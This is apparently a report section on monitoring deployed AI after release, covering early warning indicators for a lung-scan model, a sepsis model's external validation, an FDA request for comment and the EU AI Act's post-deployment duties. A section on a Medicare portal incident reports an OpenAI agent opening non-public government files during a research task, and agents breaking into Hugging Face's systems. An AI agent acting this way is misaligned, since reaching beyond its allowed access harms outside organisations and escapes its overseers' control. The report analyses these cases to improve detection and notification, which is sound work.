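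### Checking early indicators against final results

To avoid waiting 14 months to discover a fault, hospitals need earlier signs of trouble. They can watch for changes in the model's inputs, such as scans from a new machine, or in its output, such as a jump in the share of patients it rates as high-risk. These changes are visible within days, but many are harmless.

Hospitals can also track how often doctors override the model, but this number is hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 15% of cases to 5%, the advice may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. A hospital could find out which explanation is right by asking a second doctor to read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's advice.

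Early outcomes, such as patients returning with symptoms within three months, are closer to what matters, but the hospital has to check them against final results before relying on them. Suppose it looks back at 1,000 patients whose 12-month results it knows. Within three months, 12 of the 20 patients with a missed cancer had returned, and 98 of the other 980 had returned for unrelated reasons. Patients who returned were about 12 times as likely to have a missed cancer as those who didn't, so they are well worth examining again.

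Still, the total number of returns is a poor way to detect a rise in missed cancers. If missed cancers doubled from 20 to 40, returns would rise only from 110 to about 120, which could easily be due to chance. A narrower indicator would work better. Suppose the hospital counts only returns in which a doctor finds a new lung problem, and these are 10 of the 20 patients with missed cancers and 10 other patients. Doubling the missed cancers would then raise the count from 20 to about 30.

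An indicator that worked for one version of a model can fail for the next. If an update makes the model miss slow-growing tumours that cause no early symptoms, returns won't rise. The early ratings in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had a similar weakness. Each month, when the final results for a group of patients arrive, the owner should therefore compare them with that group's early indicators from a year before.

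A hospital can act on an early indicator without being certain if the action takes few resources and is easy to undo. For example, it could go back to the previous version of the model for a few weeks while someone investigates, but it would want stronger evidence before abandoning the model altogether.

### Medical AI

Follow-up of AI systems is most developed in medicine, partly because hospitals already record diagnoses and deaths. But hospitals can use a model widely before outsiders check how well it works.

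Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, also supplied a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared an early version's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

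Some of the gap may come from differences in the patients or in how each side defined sepsis. But a hospital that buys a model needs to know how it performs on its own patients, using a definition its doctors accept. Sepsis develops within days, so a hospital wouldn't have had to wait long for outcomes. It could have run the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, so that they couldn't affect treatment, and then compared the scores with the diagnoses.

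In 2025 the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what they track, over what period, what prompts a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use on a large scale. The request was for discussion only and proposed no rules. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. Practice in medicine is probably still uneven, since a regulator would hardly need to ask such basic questions if there were an established method.

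The request gives device logs, electronic health records and reports from patients as examples of data that could be used to evaluate a device. Logs can show what the model advised, health records can supply the diagnosis, and patients can report things that may appear in neither, such as whether they are still in pain. The doctor's own first judgment may appear in none of these sources, so the hospital has to record it separately.

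The FDA asks how companies use clinical outcomes to update their models, and what training or communication helps users as a system changes. It doesn't ask whether doctors find out what happened to the patients they treated with a device's help, so a manufacturer could answer every question well while those doctors learn nothing from their results.

European Union medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, so this duty doesn't depend on the timetable for the EU's newer AI rules. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* reports that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on this monitoring in 2025.

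### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act of 2024 calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It places special duties on both when the system is "high-risk", a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems and a year later for those built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide, says the EU delayed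 the duties because the technical standards and the bodies that would assess systems weren't ready. A grace period generally keeps older systems outside the Act until their design changes significantly.

Three articles deal with what happens after deployment.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents | Provider and regulator |
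| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them | Regulator |

Suppose a hiring tool gives unfairly low scores to people who have taken career breaks. Under Article 26, an employer must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions mention only technical failures, such as missing scores, the employer could follow them and never notice the problem. The employer would notice more by comparing scores with later performance, but it could do this only for the people it hired.

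Article 72 is more promising because a provider with a hundred customers could detect a pattern that no single employer has enough applicants to see. But the Act states only that the data may come from deployers or other sources, so what the provider can detect depends largely on what employers agree to share. The provider would still have no results for rejected applicants.

Article 73, which requires serious incidents to be reported, would probably not help. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The tool's scores might amount to unlawful discrimination because women take more career breaks than men, but no single rejection would reveal this. The article is better suited to sudden, visible harm, though for medical devices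 it covers only breaches of fundamental rights because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

The Act also requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but many outcomes take longer to appear. An employer that deletes its logs after six months can't connect a one-year appraisal with the score that led to the hire. When outcomes take longer, organisations should keep at least the follow-up record until the result is known, if data protection law allows it.

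The effect of Article 72 may depend on guidance that the European Commission has yet to write. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish this guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026. If the new template includes questions about which final outcomes providers will collect, when and from whom, Article 72 could become a source of real outcome feedback. If it covers only "performance", providers could just report how often the system was available and how fast it ran.

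The Omnibus also changed where some incident reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model, it will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, a central EU body. The AI Office must promptly inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The person harmed may live in another country, and the new provision doesn't require the AI Office to inform the authority there.

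None of the three articles requires anyone to tell the recruiter who followed a score how the new employee turned out. Under the law, information goes to the provider and the regulator, who can correct a fault for everyone. Employers who want their recruiters to learn as well will have to arrange that themselves.

### The Medicare portal incident

A developer can also be slow to learn what its own system has done. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model, to research medical spending. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents presented to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

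| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are informed | 92 |

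(Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date, which adds a day.)

OpenAI found the incident during a review of past agent runs, which it began after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare incident much later or not at all. Up to 54 days passed before it knew, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. The agency then closed the site in less than six days. The agency checked the inbox only once a day, which the responsible minister admitted could be better, but this accounted for about a day and a half of the delay.

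OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring while training new models. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," he said, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company also promised a task force with independent Australian experts. It will focus on better notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

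Immediate notice would have removed most of the 29 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before anyone at the company knew, so it is arguably the more important of the two promises. It is too early to tell whether either will work.

OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents on 16 September. It intends to publish simple cases within six or 12 business days, but puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication is reasonable because announcing a weakness before someone repairs it could help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to privately warning the affected organisation, which needs to know about the weakness to repair it.

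A 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The EU rule itself would probably not have covered an internal model, even if the incident had happened in Europe. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### Cost, privacy and divided records

The lung-scan hospital has 200 outcomes to trace each month. If software finds 160 of them and a clerk needs 15 minutes for each of the other 40, the clerk's work takes ten hours a month. The clerk could instead trace a random ten of the 40 in two and a half hours, and the hospital could count each of those results four times to represent all 40. Sampling makes the monthly figures less precise, so the hospital might trace every patient treated in the first few months after an update and use a sample at other times.

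Following only a tenth of all patients would cost even less, but the hospital would need two years instead of two and a half months to collect 480 results. A small sample may also be useless for detecting a rare but serious harm.

Follow-up also means keeping personal information for longer. The hospital can limit the privacy risk by storing the code that links each record to a patient in a separate place and deleting it once the outcome is recorded. It should also collect only the outcome it needs, such as whether a patient developed lung cancer, and not the rest of their medical history.

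Checking for unfairness requires more sensitive data. A hospital can't find out whether a model misses more cancers in one ethnic group unless it knows its patients' ethnicity. The Omnibus makes such checks easier by allowing deployers, as well as providers, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

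Often no single organisation holds the whole record. The hospital has the scan and the doctor's decision, the vendor may have the model's logs, and a cancer registry may be the first to learn of a diagnosis made elsewhere. The hospital can agree on a shared case code with the vendor and the registry, and its contract can require the vendor to announce every new version. If the registry can't release individual diagnoses, it could match the codes itself and return only the number of cancers for each version. The system's owner could then see whether an update had done harm, but the doctor still wouldn't know which of her patients had cancer.

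### The incentive not to look

A vendor that discovers a fault may lose customers, and a hospital that finds out it has harmed patients may have to compensate them. Legal deadlines can also discourage organisations from looking for problems. Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so an organisation that never looks can keep it from starting. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring providers to collect data actively, but a regulator will find it harder to prove that a company searched badly than that it reported late.

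Counting reported incidents can strengthen the incentive not to look for problems. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If another company's agents had done the same things but the company had reviewed nothing, it would have had no incidents to report. Regulators and customers should therefore ask how many cases a company checked, and how many due outcomes it obtained, before they compare how many problems it found. They can also penalise concealment and delay more heavily than the discovery of a fault.

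Hospitals have a similar problem among their own staff. A manager who persuaded colleagues to buy a model has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't work. The hospital can have someone who had no part in the purchase collect and report the results, and can set the date of the first report before anyone knows what it will contain.
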